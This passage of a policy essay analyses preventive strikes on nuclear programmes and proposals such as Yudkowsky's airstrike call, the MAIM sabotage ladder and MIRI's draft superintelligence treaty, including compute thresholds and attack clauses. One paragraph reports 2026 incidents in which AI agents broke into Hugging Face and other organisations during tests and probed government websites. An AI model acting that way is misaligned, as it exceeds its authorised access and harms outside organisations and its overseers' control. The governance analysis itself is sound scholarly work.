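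There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build a bomb. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Ali Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme, but his successors may decide differently.

### What lesson do other governments draw?

Many commentators think the lesson is to get a bomb quickly. Foreign powers overthrew Saddam Hussein in Iraq, helped to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, and bombed Iran, all when those states had no nuclear weapons. Nobody has attacked North Korea since it built its arsenal.

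North Korea's government has publicly drawn this lesson. It said in 2003 that Iraq had brought on the invasion by letting inspectors disarm it, and in 2011 it said that Libya's agreement to disarm was a trick that had prepared the way for an attack. That year Iran's supreme leader, Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. These statements show which arguments the two governments found useful, but they do not prove that what happened to Iraq or Libya changed what either of them did.

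The dates rule out some of the larger claims. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT two months before the invasion of Iraq and tested its first bomb five years before the war in Libya, so Libya can't have been the reason it built the bomb. Libya's fate may have made North Korea less willing to disarm later, and in 2018 North Korean officials angrily rejected an American suggestion that they follow the "Libya model". It is far from certain that Gaddafi would have had a weapon by 2011 if he had kept his programme, because much of his centrifuge equipment was still in crates when he gave it up.

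Some evidence supports the opposite lesson. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran halted its organised weapons work in the autumn of 2003, a few months after American troops reached Baghdad. Libya admitted to its own weapons programme that December. Both governments may have feared that they would be invaded next. But Iran's plant at Natanz had become public the year before, and in October 2003 Western governments had seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, so each had another reason to back down.

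The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, argued that the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 could undermine the non-proliferation system that the United States had helped to create. This prediction is reasonable, but there is no public evidence so far that any government has started a weapons programme because of the strikes. This lack of evidence is only a weak reason to doubt the prediction, since a secret programme could take years to come to light.

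Iran's experience suggests that stopping halfway is dangerous. The country had enough material for about ten bombs but no bomb, which alarmed its enemies without deterring them. Another government could conclude that it should finish quickly, or that it should never start. North Korea could take the first course partly because its artillery near Seoul protected it before it had nuclear weapons, and few other states have similar protection.

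### Programmes that ended without a strike

Several governments have given up nuclear weapons work, or accepted limits on it, without anyone bombing their plants.

| State | What it gave up or limited | Main reasons | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1976 | Purchase of a French reprocessing plant | American pressure | Continued American protection |
| Taiwan, 1977 and 1988 | Reprocessing work, then its main research reactor | American pressure | Continued American support |
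| South Africa, 1989–91 | Six finished bombs | End of the war in Angola, approaching end of white rule | Joined the NPT in 1991 |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1990–91 | Secret military programmes | Civilian government, better relations | Inspected each other's plants, later joined the NPT |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, frozen until 2002 | Promise of two reactors and fuel oil | Agreement collapsed; nuclear test in 2006 |
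| Ukraine, 1994–96 | Soviet warheads on its territory | Money, reactor fuel and security assurances | Russian attacks in 2014 and 2022 |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuges and a bomb design | Sanctions, exposure, possibly fear of attack | Normal relations, then NATO's air war in 2011 |
| Iran, 2015 | Nearly all its enriched uranium, about two-thirds of its centrifuges | Relief from sanctions | United States left the agreement in 2018 |

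Some of these arrangements gained more time than strikes have, by most estimates. North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, although it secretly worked on enrichment during that time. The 2015 agreement with Iran also let inspectors count the country's remaining uranium. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, cites Libya as an example of a less drastic solution that may appear if a government delays an attack.

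The comparison is somewhat unfair to strikes, because governments tend to bomb the programmes they have least hope of ending by other means. That alone would give strikes a worse record. Washington could threaten to withdraw its support from South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for their defence, but it had no such leverage over Iraq, Syria or Iran.

Force did help to end one nuclear weapons programme, Iraq's, which never restarted after 1991. The bombing that year missed much of it, but inspectors with a Security Council mandate found and destroyed the rest, while sanctions made it hard for Iraq to buy replacements. No inspectors have had that kind of access in Iran since June 2025.

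Agreements have a different weakness in that the stronger side may not keep them. Braut-Hegghammer noted that Iran, Iraq and Libya had each offered the United States their nuclear capabilities in return for better relations. A government considering such an offer now can see that Libya handed over its equipment and Iran shipped out most of its uranium, and that the United States later joined a war against Libya and bombed Iran.

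## Are AI projects being presented as existential threats?

No state is known to have attacked another's AI project because it thought the project endangered the world. A government that wanted to do so would need a reason it could give in public. George W. Bush felt he lacked one when Israel asked him to bomb Syria's reactor. Some researchers and campaigners now offer such a reason by warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, and a few of them want governments to be ready to use force against anyone who tries to build it. In securitization theory, they have made a "securitizing move", whose success depends on the governments that would have to act on it.

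### "A rogue datacenter"

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the bluntest call for force in a *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He believes that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, it will kill everyone. He asked governments to shut down the large clusters of chips that companies use to train their most powerful models, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every such chip sold. He allowed no exceptions, even for governments and armies. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

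Yudkowsky applied the word "rogue" to a data centre, and he meant the threat of a strike for strong countries as well as weak ones. He later explained that the allies should strike even if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power such as Russia. He thought they should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation, but he did not want them to use nuclear weapons first. His proposal is more even-handed than the past treatment of nuclear newcomers, but a coalition might be no more willing to strike Russia than American presidents were to strike China and North Korea.

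He conceded that treaties normally bind only the states that join them, and that an alliance prepared to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He offered Osirak as a precedent, arguing that without that raid Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. One reader, who thought Israel had been right to carry out the raid, replied that it was unlawful and that no treaty had sanctioned it. The reader was correct about the law. The claim about Kuwait is also doubtful, since the raid seems to have strengthened Saddam Hussein's wish for a bomb.

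Osirak is also a poor precedent because Iraq had joined the NPT, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to enforce an AI treaty against countries that had not joined it. India, Israel and Pakistan are closer parallels because they never joined the NPT, and nobody bombed their reactors. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that attacking countries whether or not they had signed went considerably beyond giving a treaty "teeth".

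Another critic imagined Uganda training a model to find a cure for a local disease, then being bombed under a treaty it had never signed. A defender answered that nobody may force others to play Russian roulette, even for a good cause. That answer is strong if the danger is as obvious as it is in Russian roulette, but most governments have not accepted that it is. The critic also worried that false reports of hidden chips could start a war, as false reports of hidden weapons helped start the Iraq War.

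In a later post, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky admitted that a treaty of this kind is "an invocation of force". He argued that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it. This is his best answer to a comparison with the rogue-state lists, because a government could stay safe by keeping its chips under international supervision, while one labeled a rogue state had no such clear way to protect itself.

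### From extinction warnings to "small pariah states"

Other warnings have come with much smaller demands. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament within months. The European Union then regulated AI through an ordinary law.

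In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and there was strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed the statement. It didn't single out any country or propose a penalty, so people who would never support an air strike could sign it.

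MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) set out the steps to a ban in more detail in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI work, and then use it for a worldwide halt. They accept that there may be no consensus for a halt yet. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high in a world where states hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. These ratings are their own judgements, and the low rating assumes that the main powers have agreed to the halt.

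In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) approach AI as a national security problem. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They think voluntary pauses will fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that "without the threat of force", states will break treaties. They therefore expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

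Hendrycks and colleagues treat a great power that builds a dangerous AI as a rival to deter, but they would deny small pariah states AI chips altogether. They write that nations share an interest in keeping the chips from "rogue actors", whom they define as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", and they compare restricting the chips to the controls once placed on uranium.

They propose dealing with rogue actors by tracking chips, protecting AI models from theft and screening users. They discuss strikes on data centres mainly as threats great powers might make against each other. Most of their argument about rogue actors concerns terrorists. But they give no test for who counts as a pariah, and the word's meaning has changed before. In the 1970s, American scholars applied it to Taiwan, which now makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

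### What carries the stigma?

These proposals attach the stigma to different things, which determines who would suffer from it.

| What carries the stigma | Example | Who would feel it first | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology | Yudkowsky's article, the 2025 statement | The leading American and Chinese developers | The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons for all its members |
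| Reckless conduct | Demands for outside checks on AI companies | Any developer that loses control of its systems | IAEA findings, if the Board treated every state alike |
| A class of states | "Small pariah states" in *Superintelligence Strategy* | Weak countries with bad reputations | The American lists of rogue states |

AI would repeat the nuclear pattern, with one rule for the established powers and another for selected newcomers, only if the stigma fell on a class of states. A taboo on the technology would require the United States to give up the most, and if the stigma were on reckless conduct, the first cases would also have been American.

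The best documented incidents of 2026 involved systems built by leading American companies. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites.

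American politicians responded to the Hugging Face break-in by ordinary means. Axios reported in September that a senator had opened an inquiry. Washington would probably have treated a similar break-in by North Korean software as a hostile act. Part of that difference would be reasonable, since OpenAI had not meant to attack anyone and let outsiders investigate afterwards. The American record of such incidents is longer partly because American companies build the most capable systems and have published their failures. A smaller country's project might have had accidents that nobody reported. But the public record of 2026 contains no evidence that small or hostile states were the main source of runaway AI.

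### Humanity or the nation

People who call AI an existential threat disagree about who is in danger. Some mean all of humanity, and others mean their own country if a rival gets ahead. Scholars call the first kind of claim "macrosecuritization".

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. Most of the technical experts spoke of humanity, while the focus of government bodies varied with their roles. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, mentioned China 696 times in one report. Militarization accounted for about 11 per cent of the passages the researchers coded in that report, and regulation for 3 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the figures were about 2 per cent and 20 per cent. The researchers chose the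 25 texts themselves, so the study cannot show how common each view is, and one would expect a security commission to write about adversaries. The study does show that two official bodies could both call AI a security problem and want quite different responses.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish a threat, which has an identifiable enemy and calls for emergency measures, from a risk, which officials manage through rules and safety margins. Biden's order mostly treated AI as a risk. It made developers of very large models report their training and test results, much as drug companies and aircraft makers must report theirs. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think treating AI as a threat could, at the extreme, tempt a state to strike a rival's data centres before the rival gained an unbeatable lead.

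Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain why warnings on behalf of humanity often fail. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which studied attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, biological weapons around 1970, and AI since 2014. No world government can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Sears argued that they agree to extraordinary measures only when they fear the shared danger more than they fear each other. Three conditions affect this: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence their government, and what leaders personally believe.

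Other cases fit Sears's argument. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, found that no attempt to securitize nuclear weapons or climate change for humanity as a whole had succeeded. *Emergency measures*, a comparison of terrorism and climate change, describes as puzzling the much higher priority governments gave terrorism, which had killed comparatively few people. Sears's theory offers a possible explanation, since terrorism, unlike climate change, involves an enemy.

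In the American debate about AI, the enemy is usually China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives, including *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author Wang, presented China, more than AI itself, as the existential threat. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies Sears's theory to a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and argues that his appeal to national security makes co-operation on the shared danger harder. Washington think tanks have since made similar arguments about national security. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) opens with a chapter on how China's advanced AI threatens American security. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject limits on a technology that could greatly increase a state's power.

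China's government also presents AI as a security matter, but mainly to promote its development. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government used the language of security to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how the success of OpenAI's chatbot made Beijing worry about falling behind and about what such systems might tell Chinese citizens. Beijing responded with rules for AI that generates text and images. Here the perceived danger is to the Communist Party's rule, and the remedy is national AI under political control.

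National fears can still produce measures that help everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of the United States, which gave up biological weapons before states negotiated the ban, partly to keep the weapons from spreading to its enemies. A government that fears AI-designed germs might order its own companies to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. But if it mainly fears losing an AI race, it will be less willing to accept such limits.

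*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue that delay makes agreement harder. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, countries had built their defence around the weapon. The chance of disaster in any one year also looked small enough to leave the problem to someone else. The author thinks AI may follow the same course.

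Successfully presenting AI projects as existential threats would create a different problem. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warned that measures taken in humanity's name could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". The most powerful states are likely to decide what threatens humanity and what may be done about it. A coalition that bombed data centres could be accused of serving such interests even if its members sincerely feared extinction.

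### Who has accepted the claim?

By the autumn of 2026 some of the people building the most powerful AI systems were asking for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global co-operation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, warning about a technology their own companies make rather than accusing another country, as Colin Powell had done there in 2003.

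The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Anthropic has tended to claim both that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that America should keep a decisive lead over China. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the safety rules are part of America's effort to stay ahead.

President Trump accepted neither a ban nor a compulsory slowdown. His stated policy, quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, is "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Associated Press reported that in late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in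 court.

Roe's distinction between agreeing that something is a threat and approving extraordinary means to stop it applies here. Amodei, Altman and many researchers have accepted that the danger is real. But by early October 2026 the American president, whose support any worldwide ban would need, had not approved even ordinary compulsory limits, let alone force, so a strike in humanity's name is unlikely for now. A government that feared a rival's lead, however, could strike on national grounds without persuading anyone that AI might cause extinction.

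On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Beijing called it simply an AI dialogue. Talks fall far short of a ban, but Sears thought that earlier efforts had lacked agreement between great powers. Such an agreement could also leave smaller countries more exposed. Russia and China have protected Syria and Iran in the Security Council, but a small state with an AI project would have no such protector if Washington and Beijing agreed that it was a danger.

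## Would proposed bans on superintelligence bind strong and weak states alike?

If the United States and China agreed to stop anyone from building superintelligence, other countries would want to know what the two powers could do to them. Two detailed proposals suggest possible answers. Under MAIM, each great power would hold the others back by threatening to sabotage their projects, so they would need no treaty. MIRI researchers have instead drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would both stop their own projects and then supervise everyone else.

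### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with two outcomes a government would fear if a rival raced towards superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or it might keep control and gain weapons nobody could resist, such as a missile defence good enough to cancel out other states' nuclear arsenals. Either fear would give the government a strong reason to wreck the project before it was finished, and a state that expected this would have much less reason to start one.

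They describe a ladder of attacks, in rising order of severity:

1. Espionage against the developers' messages, phones and offices.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints its makers.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants.
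5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training a large model often fails for ordinary reasons, so its developers may not recognise sabotage, much as the planners of Stuxnet hoped Iran would blame bad parts. Defending a project would also be difficult, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

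In their view the great powers are already in this position, but keeping it stable would take some work. The Cold War superpowers agreed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. By analogy, AI powers should avoid fortifying their data centres, build them far from cities, and make clear which acts would bring which response. They should also accept inspections, so that a rival can tell whether a data centre is being used in a bid for dominance or only to run a chatbot.

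Hendrycks and colleagues openly call the sabotage "preventive", while most governments have been less frank about bombing reactors. Only the attacker decides when a project is dangerous enough to sabotage, so a state can expect an attack if any rival considers the risk unacceptable.

MAIM is mutual only among states that can threaten each other's AI projects. A middle-sized country might manage the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, such as espionage, since one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, could be enough to spy on most AI companies. But it could hardly bomb an American or Chinese data centre and expect to survive the response.

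### A separate rule for "rogue actors"

Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation instead of deterrence for terrorists and "small pariah states." They argue that great powers can restrain each other's intentions by threatening sabotage, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so others must limit what these actors can do. Governments would license each sale of advanced AI chips, and the chips could report their location and switch off if someone smuggled them across a border.

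The two rules depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM "requires that destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors", and that stopping smuggling keeps decisions with "more responsible states". American officials made a similar argument about Iraq, that ordinary deterrence does not work on rogue states. The reasoning is more persuasive about terrorists, who have no data centres to lose, than about a small government that has one.

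They also cite the NPT as a treaty that united the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists. The NPT may have helped with that, but it mainly binds governments. The comparison therefore makes a restriction on weaker states look more like ordinary police work than it is.

Most countries are neither great powers nor pariahs. Brazil and Saudi Arabia, for example, could presumably buy chips under licence, but they could expect sabotage if they tried to build superintelligence and could do little to stop an American or Chinese attempt.

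### What the MIRI draft would ban

A treaty could in principle treat states more equally by forbidding the same thing to all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work for MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, and published the draft that November as an example of what a ban could look like. They accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

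The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the total computation used in training, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. It measures hardware against the H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

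| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; approved methods only; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, except for uses the treaty's technical body considers safe, such as some medical systems |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
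| Owning computing power equal to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Otherwise, developers could keep making more capable systems without exceeding the limits on computation.

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that would run the agreement. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that sets the detailed rules. It could admit other countries later, but MIRI's *Summary* says it would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of those two. Scher and colleagues argue that this membership reflects who already holds power over AI, and that a small council could change the rules quickly.

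Countries that did not join would find it hard to get AI chips. Members could trade chips with each other fairly freely under supervision, but the draft has a "presumption of denial" for sales to anyone else. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get than chips, even for members, because the United States and China would both have to approve each transfer. A country could therefore join, obey every rule and still be unable to build a chip industry because the United States or China objected.

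Taiwan, the main maker of AI chips, would be in an especially awkward position because its disputed status makes membership difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept the rules without formally joining, as it does with the NPT. China would then have a veto over how the agreement treated Taiwan's most important industry.

### How long would it take to break the limit?

The time a training run needs is the total number of operations divided by the number of chips and the speed of each. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a standard level of precision, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. Suppose it manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. For 1,000 chips, the calculation is:

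10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips, assuming that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and run half the time. On either estimate, a small laboratory with unmonitored chips could reach the lower limit quickly but would need years to reach the upper one.

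The 1,000-chip cluster is the most relevant to smaller states. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million before buildings and electricity. Many governments could afford that. The chips would draw about as much power as 1,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but they call it "unclear" whether agencies could find one with 1,000. A coalition might therefore have to decide whether to act against such a cluster based on smuggling records, an informer or a guess about a warehouse.

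The limits could also tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as methods improve, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computation. The research ban aims to slow this progress. The head of the technical body could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk, although the Council would have to approve any change lasting longer than that. A legal project could therefore be banned with little warning.

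### When could a member attack?

Article XII of the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" if it had "credible evidence" that a state or group was working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or "imminently" intended to. These actions may include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The target need not be a member, so members could attack a country for breaking rules it had never accepted.

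Another clause, in Article II, makes the trigger easier to meet by treating unauthorised training beyond the draft's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose a non-member used its 1,000 chips to train a large medical model with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's purpose would be harmless, but the draft would not require attackers to prove otherwise. Owning the chips would probably not meet the trigger, because the presumption covers training, not hardware.

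Article XII also has several limits that the justifications for bombing Iran lacked:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try other measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The attacker must publish a statement that names the targets, explains the purpose and says what would end the attack.
- It may not use the attack as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or other military aims.
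- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the threat has ended, or once the target has given up the chips.

These are real restraints, but the emergency exception could remove the most important one. The run on 1,000 chips would take 29 days, and sanctions seldom change a government's policy in a month. If the coalition learned of the run halfway through, it would have two weeks left, and an attacker could honestly say that it had no time to try anything else. The draft's dispute procedure gives a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself, but gives a non-member no right to a hearing.

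The attacker would not need prior permission, but the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards and could respond to a violation with sanctions or by taking away AI hardware. However, the Council acts by consensus, and the draft does not require members to recuse themselves from reviews of their own attacks. The United States and China could therefore each block penalties for their own strikes. Requiring recusal would leave each to be judged by its main rival alone, which neither would be likely to accept.

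Other members would also promise not to treat a strike that met the conditions as aggression, and not to retaliate with sanctions or reprisals. A member whose own data centre was bombed would therefore have agreed in advance not to respond, at least if the strike was justified. The draft does not make that promise depend on the Council's review, so the victim might have to hold back before anyone had decided whether the attack was lawful.

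### The appeal to self-defence

Article XII bases the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Israel also invoked after bombing Osirak. Article XII calls such attacks "pre-emptive", but most would usually be called preventive. The draft's "imminently" refers to when the forbidden work would begin, not to when anyone would be harmed.

Supporters have a stronger last-chance argument here than Israel had in 1981. A government with a nuclear bomb can still be deterred from using it. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, there might be nobody to deter and no second chance. *Article I*, in a version of the treaty published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a note comparing a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Anyone who accepts that comparison will find it hard to justify states waiting.

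The draft, however, would allow force long before that point. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, and several companies had already gone somewhat beyond it without disaster. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. The low limit is a sensible margin when nobody knows where the danger begins. But a state that bombed a data center to stop a training run just over the limit would be attacking a project that was probably harmless, on the grounds that a later one might be dangerous. Such a project is even further from an armed attack than a half-built reactor is.

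Signing the treaty would not solve the legal problem either. Lawyers would dispute whether a member had consented in advance to force on its own territory, and a non-member would not have consented at all. The UN Charter also takes priority over other treaties under its Article 103, so two governments could not create a right to attack a third by signing a treaty.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Security Council sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. They say they use precedents to show that a measure is feasible, not that it would work. The list does show that powerful states take such measures, but only the sanctions had the Council's clear authority.

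### Who would keep the existing models?

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that companies had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Most of the leading developers were American or Chinese. The draft would let the owners keep and run these models as long as they did not train them much further. No government would gain access to another country's models unless the owner agreed. Monitored data centres could also remain privately owned.

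This resembles the NPT's 1967 cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states. A company that had trained a large model before the agreement could keep selling its services, while a latecomer could not build an equivalent without a special exemption. If members signed the agreement several years later, the early developers would have an even larger advantage to preserve.

The MIRI draft would forbid superintelligence to everyone, unlike the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to all others. Some companies have also released models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's V3, so a poorer country could run a fairly capable system without the maker's permission. It would still need chips, which a country outside the agreement could not easily buy.

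Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running because, as of August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. If later models could do much of the research, a ban on training would no longer be enough. Governments would also have to control what those models did, and the models' owners would have more to give up.

### Comparison with the NPT

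*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book's treaty, differs from the MIRI draft mainly in who governs it. Every member has one vote in a general conference. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on a fifteen-member council, but no veto. An international agency reviews training runs between the two limits, and a run may go ahead if the agency does not reply or ask for more time within 30 days. The book's *Article XII* allows the same kinds of attack, but the council must report its review of each one to all members.

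| | NPT | MIRI draft | Treaty published with the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | All members, but five may keep nuclear weapons | All members, with no exempt class | All members, with no exempt class |
| Who decides on a breach | The IAEA's Board of 35 governments, by majority | The United States and China, by consensus | A council of 15, by majority |
| Who may be struck | Nobody, under the treaty itself | Any state, member or not | Any state, member or not |
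| Who has a veto | The five nuclear-weapon states, in the Security Council | The United States and China | No single state |

Scher and colleagues write that their Executive Council "emulates" the Board of Governors, but the Council would be much more exclusive. The United States or China could block a surprise inspection of its own sites, though the two countries would still have inspectors at each other's declared data centres and would keep spying on each other. A smaller member that suspected either of them could complain but could not make the Council investigate.

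Withdrawal would also be much harder than under the NPT. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice instead of three, and during that time the departing state must destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or hand them over. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to avoid another North Korea. The coalition could probably force a small country to hand over its chips, but it is hard to see who would take them from the United States.

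### Equal rules and two enforcers

The strongest answer to a charge of favouritism is that the United States and China would have to stop first and give up the most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead" and would be costly for industry and financial markets. A company with 100,000 H100s could reach the plan's limit in seven hours, so the ban would end most of what the leading developers do, but it would hardly affect the many countries that have no such projects. Those countries now face whatever danger the leaders create, with no say in it, and a ban might protect them more than anyone.

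Scher and colleagues also give a reason for restricting smaller countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Neither power would give up its lead on those terms. In a post on countries outside the agreement, MIRI proposes making it worthwhile for them to join by offering supervised computing power and technical help, with the founding members paying for much of the early monitoring.

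This answers the charge that the ban itself is one-sided. On paper, the ban is fairer than the NPT, which sets the nuclear powers no deadline to disarm. But the objection about enforcement remains, because the United States and China would approve training runs in every member country, amend the treaty without the other members' consent and judge their own attacks. Article XII would allow Kenya and the United States to bomb each other's data centres, but only an American attack on Kenya is conceivable.

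The proposal also uses the language of outlaw states. MIRI's post warns of "rogue states" and offers the treatment of North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with countries that defy a ban. It says that Iran "is attempting to develop nuclear weapons", though American intelligence agencies did not believe this in 2025. If supporters of a ban can overstate the evidence about one of the world's most closely watched programmes, a government could overstate the evidence about a warehouse full of chips.

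Fear of each other would be the real restraint on the two leading powers under the treaty, much as in MAIM. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country shut down the other's chips. No smaller country would get such a switch. The book's council would give smaller countries more influence, since its ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. But the council, too, would review an attack only after it had happened, and the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on what they regard as a matter of survival.

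## Could force against a smaller state's AI project work?

A treaty can authorise an attack on a data centre, but the attack may not stop the project. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria destroyed reactors that stood in one place and couldn't be replaced without foreign help. A smaller state's AI project might have the same weaknesses, but its product is a computer file, which can be copied and stored elsewhere.

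### A reactor and an AI project compared

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A state could train the model at a huge, well-known campus or on a cluster of about 1,000 chips that intelligence agencies might not find.

| | Nuclear plant | Large AI campus | Cluster of 1,000 chips |
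|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Distinctive, though Syria disguised a reactor for years | Obvious, but its purpose is not | Could be in an ordinary warehouse |
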